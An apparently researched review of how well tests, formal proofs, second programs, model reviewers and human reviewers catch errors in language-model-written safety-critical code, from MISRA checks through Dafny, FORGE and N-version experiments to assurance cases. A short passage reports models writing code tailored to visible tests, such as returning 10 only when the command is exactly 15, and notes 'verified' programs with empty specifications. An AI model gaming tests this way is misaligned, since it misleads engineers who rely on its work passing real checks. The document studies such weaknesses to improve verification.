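MISRA C++ is a set of more than 200 rules, first written for the motor industry, that keep programmers away from the riskier parts of the language. One rule forbids automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers, because a small negative value can turn into a huge positive one.

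*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* compares the code five chatbots produced when asked for a program containing common checksum algorithms, which detect corrupted data. The prompt specified code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, and a static analysis tool counted the violations.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Did the program build? |
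|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes, with warnings |

Every chatbot's program contained violations, although the instructions clearly required compliance. The ranking means little, because each chatbot wrote one toy program and chose its own algorithms. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also date from 2024, so the figures are out of date. The violation counts can also mislead, because twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and the program with the fewest violations was the only one that didn't build. When the researcher pointed out a violation in one of ChatGPT's checksum functions, ChatGPT corrected it.

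A program can follow every MISRA rule and still be wrong. One of the algorithms, Fletcher-16, repeatedly takes the remainder after dividing by 255. If a programmer typed 256 instead, the code could still follow the rules, but its checksums would no longer match those of other equipment, which would then discard good messages. The study recorded rule violations and whether the programs built, but not whether the checksums were right. A rule checker takes little effort to run and is worth using on all generated code, but it can't detect this kind of mistake.

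### Tests, visible and hidden

A test checks whether a program's output is correct, but only for the inputs somebody tries. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a function that keeps an elevator command between −10 and 10 degrees. She supplies two tests, one checking that a command of 5 gives 5 and the other that 15 gives 10. A function that enforces only the upper limit passes both tests but lets a command of −15 through.

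*Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Bearss, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 on two new programming puzzles, using hidden tests, and found errors of this kind in both. One puzzle asked for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence. ChatGPT 3.5's first program looked promising but skipped the first three such primes, and a later version counted the number 5 twice. ChatGPT 4 solved this puzzle at the first attempt, as efficiently as the best of five human programmers. On the harder puzzle, one of ChatGPT 4's programs searched only as far as 100,000, so it failed many tests whose answers included larger numbers. These are old models and toy problems, but a short list of tests will miss errors that appear only with large inputs.

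Newer models pass most simple tests. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) put the success rate of frontier models at 70 to 95 per cent on one common type of benchmark. Their system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, releases a Rust program only if it passes the example tests in the task description and has a machine-checked proof. Even so, about 11 per cent of the released programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and about 15 per cent on another.

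A model may also write code for the visible tests instead of the task, for example by returning 10 only when the elevator command is exactly 15. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) withheld unit tests from the models because models could otherwise easily write programs that passed them all. They ran the tests afterwards as an additional check.

Hidden tests prevent this tailoring, but they don't help with inputs the engineer overlooked. If she never thinks of negative commands, she will leave them out of the hidden tests too.

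### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover every possible command at once. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and in Dafny the engineer could write the elevator function like this:

```
method Limit(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
  requires lo <= hi
  ensures lo <= r <= hi
  ensures lo <= x <= hi ==> r == x
{ if x < lo { r := lo; } else if x > hi { r := hi; } else { r := x; } }
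```

The first line names the inputs (a command and two limits) and the result, r. The next three lines are the specification. The caller must supply a lower limit no greater than the upper one. The result must lie within the limits, and a command already within them must be returned unchanged. The last line is the program.

Dafny turns the program and the specification into logical conditions, and a solver called Z3 tries to prove them. The program has three paths. If the command is below the lower limit, the program returns the lower limit, which is within the range because the caller must supply a lower limit no greater than the upper limit. The same argument works for a command above the upper limit. A command already within the range is returned unchanged. These three cases cover every whole number, including −15.

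The proof shows only that the code satisfies the three specification lines. Without the third, a function that always returned the lower limit would pass, and the elevator would never move. Even with all three, the specification requires only that a command above the upper limit produce a result within the range, so a program could return the lower limit and move the elevator fully the wrong way. The engineer could prevent this with two more `ensures` lines, one for commands above the range and one for commands below it.

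Dafny also needs hints to verify longer programs. For a loop, it usually needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Finding good invariants takes skill, but language models can safely take over this work because Dafny rejects any invariant it can't prove.

### Results on verified-code benchmarks

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write a program and a proof for each one that passed quality checks. The study covered three systems: Dafny; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and Lean, a proof assistant in which the model has to build more of the proof itself. Each model usually had five attempts per task and received the error messages after each failure. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference.

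An older benchmark, DafnyBench, sets an easier task. The model receives a finished program with the proof hints removed and has to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68 per cent in the original study to about 89 per cent for the strongest single model. Bursuc and colleagues give a figure of 96 per cent for the same progress, but they count a task as solved if any of the models solved it.

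Models do far worse if they also have to write the specification. The table compares these tasks.

| What the model receives | What it has to write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny program without its hints | The hints | 89% (best single model) |
| Formal specification in Dafny | Program and proof | 82% |
| Formal specification in Verus | Program and proof | 44% |
| Formal specification in Lean | Program and proof | 27% |
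| Contest problem, for a program in Rust | Specification, program and proof | 5.5% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (Vempaty and colleagues' system) |
| Task description, for a program in Lean | Specification, program and proof | About 1 in 161 |

The two Rust results can't be compared fairly, because the systems had different numbers of attempts and different chances to repair their work. The Lean result comes from the CLEVER benchmark, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite. A low score is also hard to interpret. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a failure may come from a bad specification, a bad program, or a true statement that the prover couldn't prove.

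Most of these tasks involve a single function, but flight software consists of many interdependent functions. Wei and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which the success rate fell by 92 per cent when the proof had to connect several functions. High scores on single functions are therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on a whole flight program.

A proof that a program's output is correct doesn't guarantee that the output arrives in time, and a late elevator command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI agent that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated the 52 programs into Python and ran the original tests, six passed, 44 were too slow, and two used too much memory. Some of the delay may come from the translation, since Python is slow, but none of the programs had a proven time limit.

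### Empty, weak and misled specifications

Some "verified" programs have almost no specification. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method for generating Dafny code. On 164 simple tasks with ten attempts each, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had no general claim about the result to prove. It mainly confirmed that the code was well formed and would finish. The prompt puts the expected results into test statements, which Dafny assumes are true during the proof and checks only when the program runs.

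Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs tied their proof to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the others aren't all meaningless, because an `ensures` line can state a useful requirement without referring to another document. On two harder sets of tasks, about one in ten accepted programs had such a line. The researchers blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure more than the method itself.

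Their remedy is a quick check that rejects any program whose `ensures` lines never refer to the separate specification. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a specification that is true of every result would still pass. A better check, which they credit to the VeriContest benchmark, is to test the specification by giving it wrong answers. In the elevator example, an engineer could supply the lower limit as the result for a command of 15. The five-line version would accept this answer, which would reveal the gap before anyone relied on the proof.

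A specification can also copy a program's mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for C programs that contained errors. In most cases the faulty program failed verification, as it should. When one passed, the specification had more often copied the error than been too weak to catch it. Copied errors accounted for about 82 per cent of these false acceptances for GPT-5.5. An engineer can reduce this risk by having the specification written and reviewed before the model is given any code.

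Weak specifications are easier to spot. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model-generated assertion that a list's length was at least zero, which is true of every list. Contradictory specifications would make a proof worthless, but *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found few of them. Most of the faulty specifications either didn't compile or didn't give the VeriFast verifier enough information, and both kinds of failure are visible.

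People write incomplete specifications too. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample from their translated benchmark, they found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost detail when a language model translated them between languages, and others had been incomplete from the start. Bad specifications were few in a benchmark that people had checked but made up most of the output of one automatic method, so no general rate would be useful and a project would have to measure its own.

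### Tools for C

Dafny and Lean are rare in industry, and most flight software is written in C or similar languages. Engineers can verify C code with Frama-C, a set of analysis tools, if they write a contract for each function in a notation called ACSL. A contract has the same parts as the specification of the elevator function.

*VeCoGen* (2024) describes the first tool to generate formally verified C automatically with a language model. The user supplies the contract, and the model writes several candidate programs. If none satisfies the contract, the tool returns the best one to the model with messages from the compiler and the verifier. It repeats this until a program passes or the attempts run out. The models used are now obsolete, but the division of labour suits safety-critical code because the user alone sets the requirement.

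*AutoFraming* works in the other direction and writes contracts for existing C functions. It focuses on the frame, the part of a contract that lists the memory a function may change and the memory that must stay separate. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) explain why the frame matters with a function that adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum at an address chosen by the caller. The function copies the first number to that address, then adds the second to it.

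If the list contains 3 and 5, and the caller asks for the sum to go where the 5 is, the function overwrites the 5 with 3, then adds 3 and 3 to get 6 instead of 8. An earlier tool, Preguss, had written a contract for this function, and Frama-C proved the contract in full. The contract did not require the list and the result to occupy separate memory, so it allowed this call.

The same weakness appeared on a larger scale in 84 functions from real systems, including an operating system for embedded devices and an encryption library. With Preguss, Frama-C proved 94 per cent of the individual conditions, but only a third of the functions had a frame without errors. AutoFraming raised the share of functions with an error-free frame to 92.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.7 per cent with GPT-5.2. It works out the frame by conventional program analysis and has the language model write the rest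 of the contract around it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the step that turns the analysis into fixed contract clauses, the success rate fell to 64 per cent.

These are better test cases than contest puzzles, though Zhou and colleagues left out functions whose contracts needed more advanced logic. They also acknowledge that a frame can pass their checks and still forbid some legitimate calls. A bigger limitation for a safety reviewer is that AutoFraming derives the frame from the code. If a programmer accidentally lets a function overwrite a safety limit, AutoFraming will list that limit as memory the function may change. The contract then helps engineers who call the function, but it won't identify the overwrite as a mistake.

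### FORGE: proofs about Java written by Claude

Wei and colleagues built a whole pipeline, called FORGE, to produce evidence that could support certification. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a list of numbered requirements. Conventional programs then translate the Java into a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and the events that move it from one mode to another. From the Java and the state machine, they produce input for three verifiers:

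- Dafny checks each change of mode against a contract.
- FDR4, a model checker, looks for deadlocks and endless internal loops in the controller as a whole.
- Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain properties always hold.

FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for Claude, which revises the code. The translation works only because Wei and colleagues restrict how Claude may write Java. They require nested conditions to be arranged in one particular way and forbid several modern shortcuts. These rules give FORGE a regularity similar to what AutoCert got from a code generator that repeated the same forms.

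Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The generated programs were small but not trivial, at 221 to 618 lines long.

| Feedback to Claude | Runs | Runs that passed all verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and translation errors only | 15 | 0 |
| All errors, including those from the verifiers | 15 | 15 |

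Every run with full feedback succeeded within three rounds. Claude could also revise its code in the second group of runs, so the comparison is good evidence that the runs with full feedback succeeded because of the verifiers' feedback.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the rejected programs were dangerous. All ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle rejected the chemical detector because its final mode had no way to continue, although the Java program would have behaved properly. Claude fixed this by adding an instruction to stay in the same mode. Some of these failures were therefore false alarms about safety, and the experiment doesn't separate them from real faults.

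The proofs are also less closely tied to the requirements than their number suggests, because FORGE generates Dafny's contracts from the Java code. If Claude wrote a collision-avoidance distance of 5 metres instead of 50, the contract would probably contain the same error. FORGE traces every requirement to some part of the code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing features, not incorrect ones. Their first templates also produced conditions that were always true, so programs could pass with nothing proved. They later strengthened the templates and added an automatic check for such conditions.

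No one has proved that the state machine behaves the same way as the Java program. The script that extracts it has about 4,400 lines, and an error in it could lead the verifiers to pass a controller that differs from the one on the vehicle. For certification under DO-178C, Wei and colleagues would still need to qualify the tools in this chain, validate the requirements, and show independent review, version control and a sound development process. They describe FORGE's output as evidence for a human engineer to review.

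### A collision-avoidance system built to DO-178C objectives

Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, went further through the certification process, but they don't mention using a language model. Simulink's Embedded Coder, a conventional code generator, produced most of the C code, and engineers wrote the rest by hand to connect the parts. The project illustrates the evidence that a team would also need for code from a language model.

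The system detects other aircraft near a drone and chooses a manoeuvre to avoid them. The team aimed for Level B and began by translating the requirements into logic. They then used the tool Alloy to search for situations that satisfied the requirements but shouldn't occur. It found one in which the system detected a threat and did nothing, because two requirements were unclear about when a manoeuvre should start and which threat took priority. The team corrected both requirements before any code was generated. A language model given the original wording would have had to fill in the missing details, and a system that ignored a threat could still have been proved to meet the requirements.

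Engineers then removed the C code's violations of MISRA C, the corresponding rules for C, and ran 44 test cases, all of which passed. ESBMC's mathematical analysis found no errors for any sensor values within an assumed range. Coverage was the weakest result, with simulated flights executing only 62 per cent of the statements and 39 per cent of the branches in the file that chooses the manoeuvre. Some of the unexecuted code consisted of support functions that the code generator had added. Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialised tests to raise these figures, but at Level B a certification authority would want every remaining gap in coverage closed or explained.

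The authority would also check the evidence behind the project's summary. The team's compliance tool marked all nine coding objectives as fulfilled, including the correctness of the integrated software and of a configuration data file. But Zrelli and colleagues report that they had not completed the integration phase, planned to generate the configuration data later, and still needed to test the whole system, including its integration and deployment. The reviewer named on the requirements and architecture forms was one of the two lead researchers, so an authority would want proof that he hadn't written what he reviewed.

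If a language model had written the C code, the team could have used the same rule checker, tests and ESBMC analysis without changing them. But engineers had tested the Simulink diagram before Embedded Coder turned it into C. With a language model, they would need to keep such a diagram as a reference or find another way to check the design. Planting faults in generated code and running it through this process would show how many errors each check misses, which neither project measured.

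## How well the checkers perform: second programs, second models and human reviewers

An engineer can check a program without proving it correct by having someone else write a second program from the same specification. She runs both on the same inputs and investigates whenever the outputs differ. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected. The comparison misses an error only if both programs give the same wrong answer, so its value depends on how often that happens.

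### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

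Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program was a simple anti-missile system that read up to 100 radar points, tested 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

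Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did.

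Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, since each common fault Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in versions from both universities. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the errors that remain after ordinary testing are the ones a second programmer is most likely to repeat.

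The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its proponents attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

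### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical explanation. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, whoever writes the program. The chance that a newly written program fails on input x is θ(x). The average of θ over all inputs, μ, is the chance that a random program fails on a random input.

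On a given input, two separately written programs both fail with a chance of θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

**P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ)**

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only μ². The variance term measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they were written separately.

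Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that two programs each have a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard input and never fail on the rest. Each program's average failure rate, μ, is then 0.01. If their failures were independent, both programs would fail on the same input at a rate of μ², or 0.0001. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, which is ten times higher.

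In the example, the checking program could miss as many as 10 per cent of the candidate's errors, although an engineer might expect a miss rate of 1 per cent because the checker is wrong on only 1 per cent of all inputs. The candidate makes all its errors on the hard inputs, and the checker is wrong on 10 per cent of those. The miss rate would be lower if the two programs sometimes gave different wrong answers, because the comparison would reveal those errors.

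The remedy is to find a checker that has trouble with different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to programs that people develop by different methods, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods:

**P(both fail) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

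The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative, which is better than independence. For example, if method A fails only on one tenth of the inputs and method B only on a different tenth, they never fail together. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory, but an engineer would still need evidence that two real methods differ in this way.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming two programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. If the programs must fail together less than once in a billion runs, a million tests without a joint failure are very weak evidence that they meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli also found the informal arguments for independence too weak to replace experimental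 evidence.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing 27 versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models that can write, run and correct code, called coding agents, do it quickly. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal.

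| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed 200 acceptance tests | 27 | 48 of 69 |
| Versions without a failure in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

More of the agents' programs than the students' were free of failures, though Shape of Code points out that later studies with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the students. Comparing the two groups' joint failures is misleading, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for about three-quarters of the 115 joint failures expected by chance among the agents' programs. This makes the agents' excess look smaller, at 3.7 times the expected number against ten times for the students. Within each language,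 Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, when independence predicted 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains all three. If the permitted radius were 6, the faulty programs would wrongly report that the points didn't fit.

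Changing the agent or the language helped less than one might hope. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65 per cent of the pairs from the same agent system and 55 per cent of those from different systems. Because every output is one of a few simple values, such programs would probably also have given the same wrong answers, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the failures.

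Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but it couldn't remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs contained it, because they outvoted the correct one.

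Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. It is good evidence that a vote protects against one unusually bad program, but the 121 matching pairs matter more to an engineer who wants to use a second program as a checker. Ron and colleagues also trace most errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare. The circle mistake looks more like a misconception about geometry, so rewriting the specification might not prevent it.

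The study's main limitation, like the original's, is that it used a single problem. Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed, so some pairs would have worked perfectly. An engineer couldn't have known this beforehand, and another run might turn out differently.

### Errors that language models share

Multiple-choice questions make shared errors easy to count. If two models choose at random among three wrong answers, they will pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of results and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong.

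Agreement was higher between models that came from the same developer, had the same basic architecture or were of similar size. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, probably because Meta had built one on the other. But the study found unexpectedly high agreement between some other models, so a different brand name is only weak evidence that two models will make different errors.

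More accurate models also shared more of their errors. A project that picks the two best models will have fewer errors to catch, but the second model may be less likely to catch those that remain. These results come from general questions and a task on job applications, so they don't provide a miss rate for flight code. They are consistent with the experiment on coding agents, where switching systems made only a modest difference.

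### Language models as code reviewers

Unlike someone writing a second version of a program, a reviewer sees the first author's solution and may be persuaded by it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviews of a model's code by the same model in the same conversation, by the same model in a new conversation, and by another model. It reports that pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52.2 per cent of their findings.

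Nearly half of the findings differ between reviews by the same model, so a second review does more than repeat the first. But this variation doesn't make the reviews independent. If the model has misunderstood how a thruster valve works, it can list different minor issues in each review and miss errors involving the valve every time. The number of new findings also doesn't show how many are real faults and how many are false alarms.

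*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its requirements. The models often judged correct programs to be wrong. These false alarms matter because if an automatic system sends every complaint back to the generator, the generator may rewrite code that was already right.

The final program is a better measure of a reviewer than the reviewer's comments. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests Claude and Codex as reviewers of each other's code on programming puzzles. It measures whether the program is correct after the review and counts repairs and new errors separately. The separate counts matter because a reviewer that repairs ten programs and breaks eight has the same net gain as one that repairs two and breaks none. For safety-critical code, engineers should prefer the reviewer that breaks none, or let the reviewer comment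 without changing the code.

### When one vendor's model is on both sides

A model has only weak technical independence when it reviews code written by itself or a closely related model. Even in a new conversation, it is likely to interpret an ambiguous requirement the same way as the model that wrote the code.

In the earlier example of a good generator, 100 of 1,000 candidates were bad and the checker missed 5 per cent of them, so about 0.6 per cent of the accepted candidates were bad. Suppose the candidates are functions written by a language model, and the reviewer shares the misconceptions behind 20 of the 100 bad ones. It misses all 20 and, as before, 5 per cent of the other 80, which makes 24. The bad share of accepted functions rises to about 2.6 per cent, more than four times as high.

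Engineers could easily overlook this when they test the reviewer. If they measure its miss rate by planting faults, such as a reversed sign or a deleted line, they will get the 5 per cent, because the two models have no special tendency to share faults that people invented. A more relevant test would use errors that the generator made and that engineers found by other means, such as hardware tests. The calculation should use the reviewer's miss rate on those errors.

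Using a model from a second vendor probably helps a little, but a different kind of check is likely to help more. A static analysis tool doesn't rely on an interpretation of the function's purpose, so it can't repeat a model's misunderstanding of it. A simulation that uses measured data from the vehicle could expose the misunderstanding about the thruster valve. The reason, according to Littlewood and Miller's formula, is that a second method helps more when the two methods tend to fail on different cases.

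### Language models and safety arguments

Reviewers of a safety-critical system also have to judge the argument that it is safe. An assurance case sets out this argument as a hierarchy of claims, each supported by further claims or by evidence such as test results. For a small drone, one claim might be that the battery has enough charge to complete the mission. A defeater is an objection that would undermine the claim, such as that the battery monitor is inaccurate. Assurance cases can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers may be tempted to have a language model write or review them.

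In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), two safety researchers at NASA Langley, found 14 works on such uses, eight of which studied how well they worked. Some of the eight studies tested models on the notation for assurance cases, but the answers are in manuals available online. Others tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. They concluded that none of the studies had shown the method to be effective, and that such tools remained experimental.

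*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a model now long obsolete, on claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written and missed fewer than 15 per cent. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, such as having to dodge attacking birds.

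Graydon and Lehman object that the model might have been repeating its training data, because the published examples were older than the model. This objection is strong for the collider, whose assurance case was already in the literature, but weaker for the drone, because the researchers had only recently written that case. They also object that both examples were small and that real certification needs a great deal that academic examples leave out.

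The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed are also more worrying than their number suggests, because they tended to be doubts about an assumption within the claim. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. A human analyst asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, because another signal of similar frequency might mislead the system. The model listed other problems but did not challenge the choice of signal. A reviewer who accepts the assumptions in a wrong specification will miss the kind of fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

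Using two models can widen the search. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, describes work with John Rushby in which ChatGPT and Gemini each listed defeaters for the same engineering project. The lists overlapped, but each also had some that the other lacked. Bloomfield used the overlap to estimate how many defeaters neither model had listed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

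**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of defeaters on both, and N is the estimated total. If each list has 20 defeaters and 10 are on both, the estimate is 40, of which the lists contain 30. Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 from an overall list of 40. He calls this speculative and notes that common training data limits the models' independence. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so more defeaters could be missing than the estimate implies. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they found its general class.

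Bloomfield also tested back-translation, a check often used with language models. Gemini turned 285 safety claims into short logical statements and then back into English. About 13 per cent lost or changed their meaning, and comparing the result with the original usually revealed this. But a reader who compares only the two translations can miss an error. Suppose the model translates a heading about a threat assessment as a claim that the assessment is adequate, when the author meant only that somebody had performed it. The return translation will also say "adequate", so the two translations will match.

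A newer experiment, in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review whole arguments. The models produced 960 reviews of four assurance cases, and most reviews were informative when the instructions were detailed. In the case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 identified that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with overdoses. Gemini identified this too, but wrongly reported that a claim about underdoses also had no support, apparently because the document gave both claims the same label.

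The four models gave the cases similar average ratings but rarely agreed on individual ones. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. Reviewers who agree no more than chance can't all be measuring the quality of the argument well, so their low agreement doesn't show that they would be useful as independent checks against the shared errors described earlier.

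The experiment can't show which of them was right, because there was no agreed list of the faults in these cases. Instead, one of the researchers rated all the reviews for usefulness and accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine what the models produce. Their results address part of Graydon and Lehman's criticism by showing that models can find some real gaps, but they don't include a miss rate. A study could measure one by planting known gaps in an assurance case and counting how many the models and human reviewers each missed.

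### Human reviewers

People catch some faults that tests miss. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for three widely used open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that judges patches by running tests, and the main analysis covered patches that had passed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

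According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which makes the code harder to maintain but may not affect safety. Half is therefore too high an estimate of the tests' miss rate.

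The figure already allows for disagreement between reviewers. METR also submitted 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time received a score of 50 per cent. Some of the rejections of human-written patches may have been right, but others suggest that whether a patch passes depends partly on who reviews it.

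The models in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025, and they had a single attempt with no chance to respond to comments. Newer models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tests they normally use. METR claims only that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how many patches a project would accept, not that the models are incapable of writing acceptable ones.

A reviewer may become less careful when a tool is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than people who had no aid. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such research,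 *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found the effect in experts as well as beginners and reported that simple practice did not remove it.

Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's work is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models in safety engineering. This matters for any plan that makes a person the last check on a language model. Writing a safety argument forces an engineer to think about the system, whereas approving a fluent draft may not. Bloomfield warns that the models are persuasive and that reviewers may be tempted to check less carefully. As a precaution, reviewers can write down the hazards they expect before they see the model's list.

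Most measurements of AI-written code come from ordinary software. The maintainers in METR's study work on tools for machine learning, documentation and testing, and the experiments on model reviewers used short programs. A reviewer of flight software usually has detailed requirements to compare with the code and more time to do it, which should lower the miss rate. But the code may also depend on physics that the reviewer doesn't know, which could raise it. The figures are better for comparing kinds of check than for predicting how many faults those checks would miss on a flight project.

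### Independent recalculation in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy provides a better measurement of how well a second program checks a plan. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, an optimiser chooses the shapes and strengths of the radiation beams to give the tumour a high dose and the healthy tissue around it a low one. The hospital checks each plan before treatment, either by delivering the beams to a detector and comparing the readings with the predicted dose, or by having a separate program recalculate the dose from the plan.

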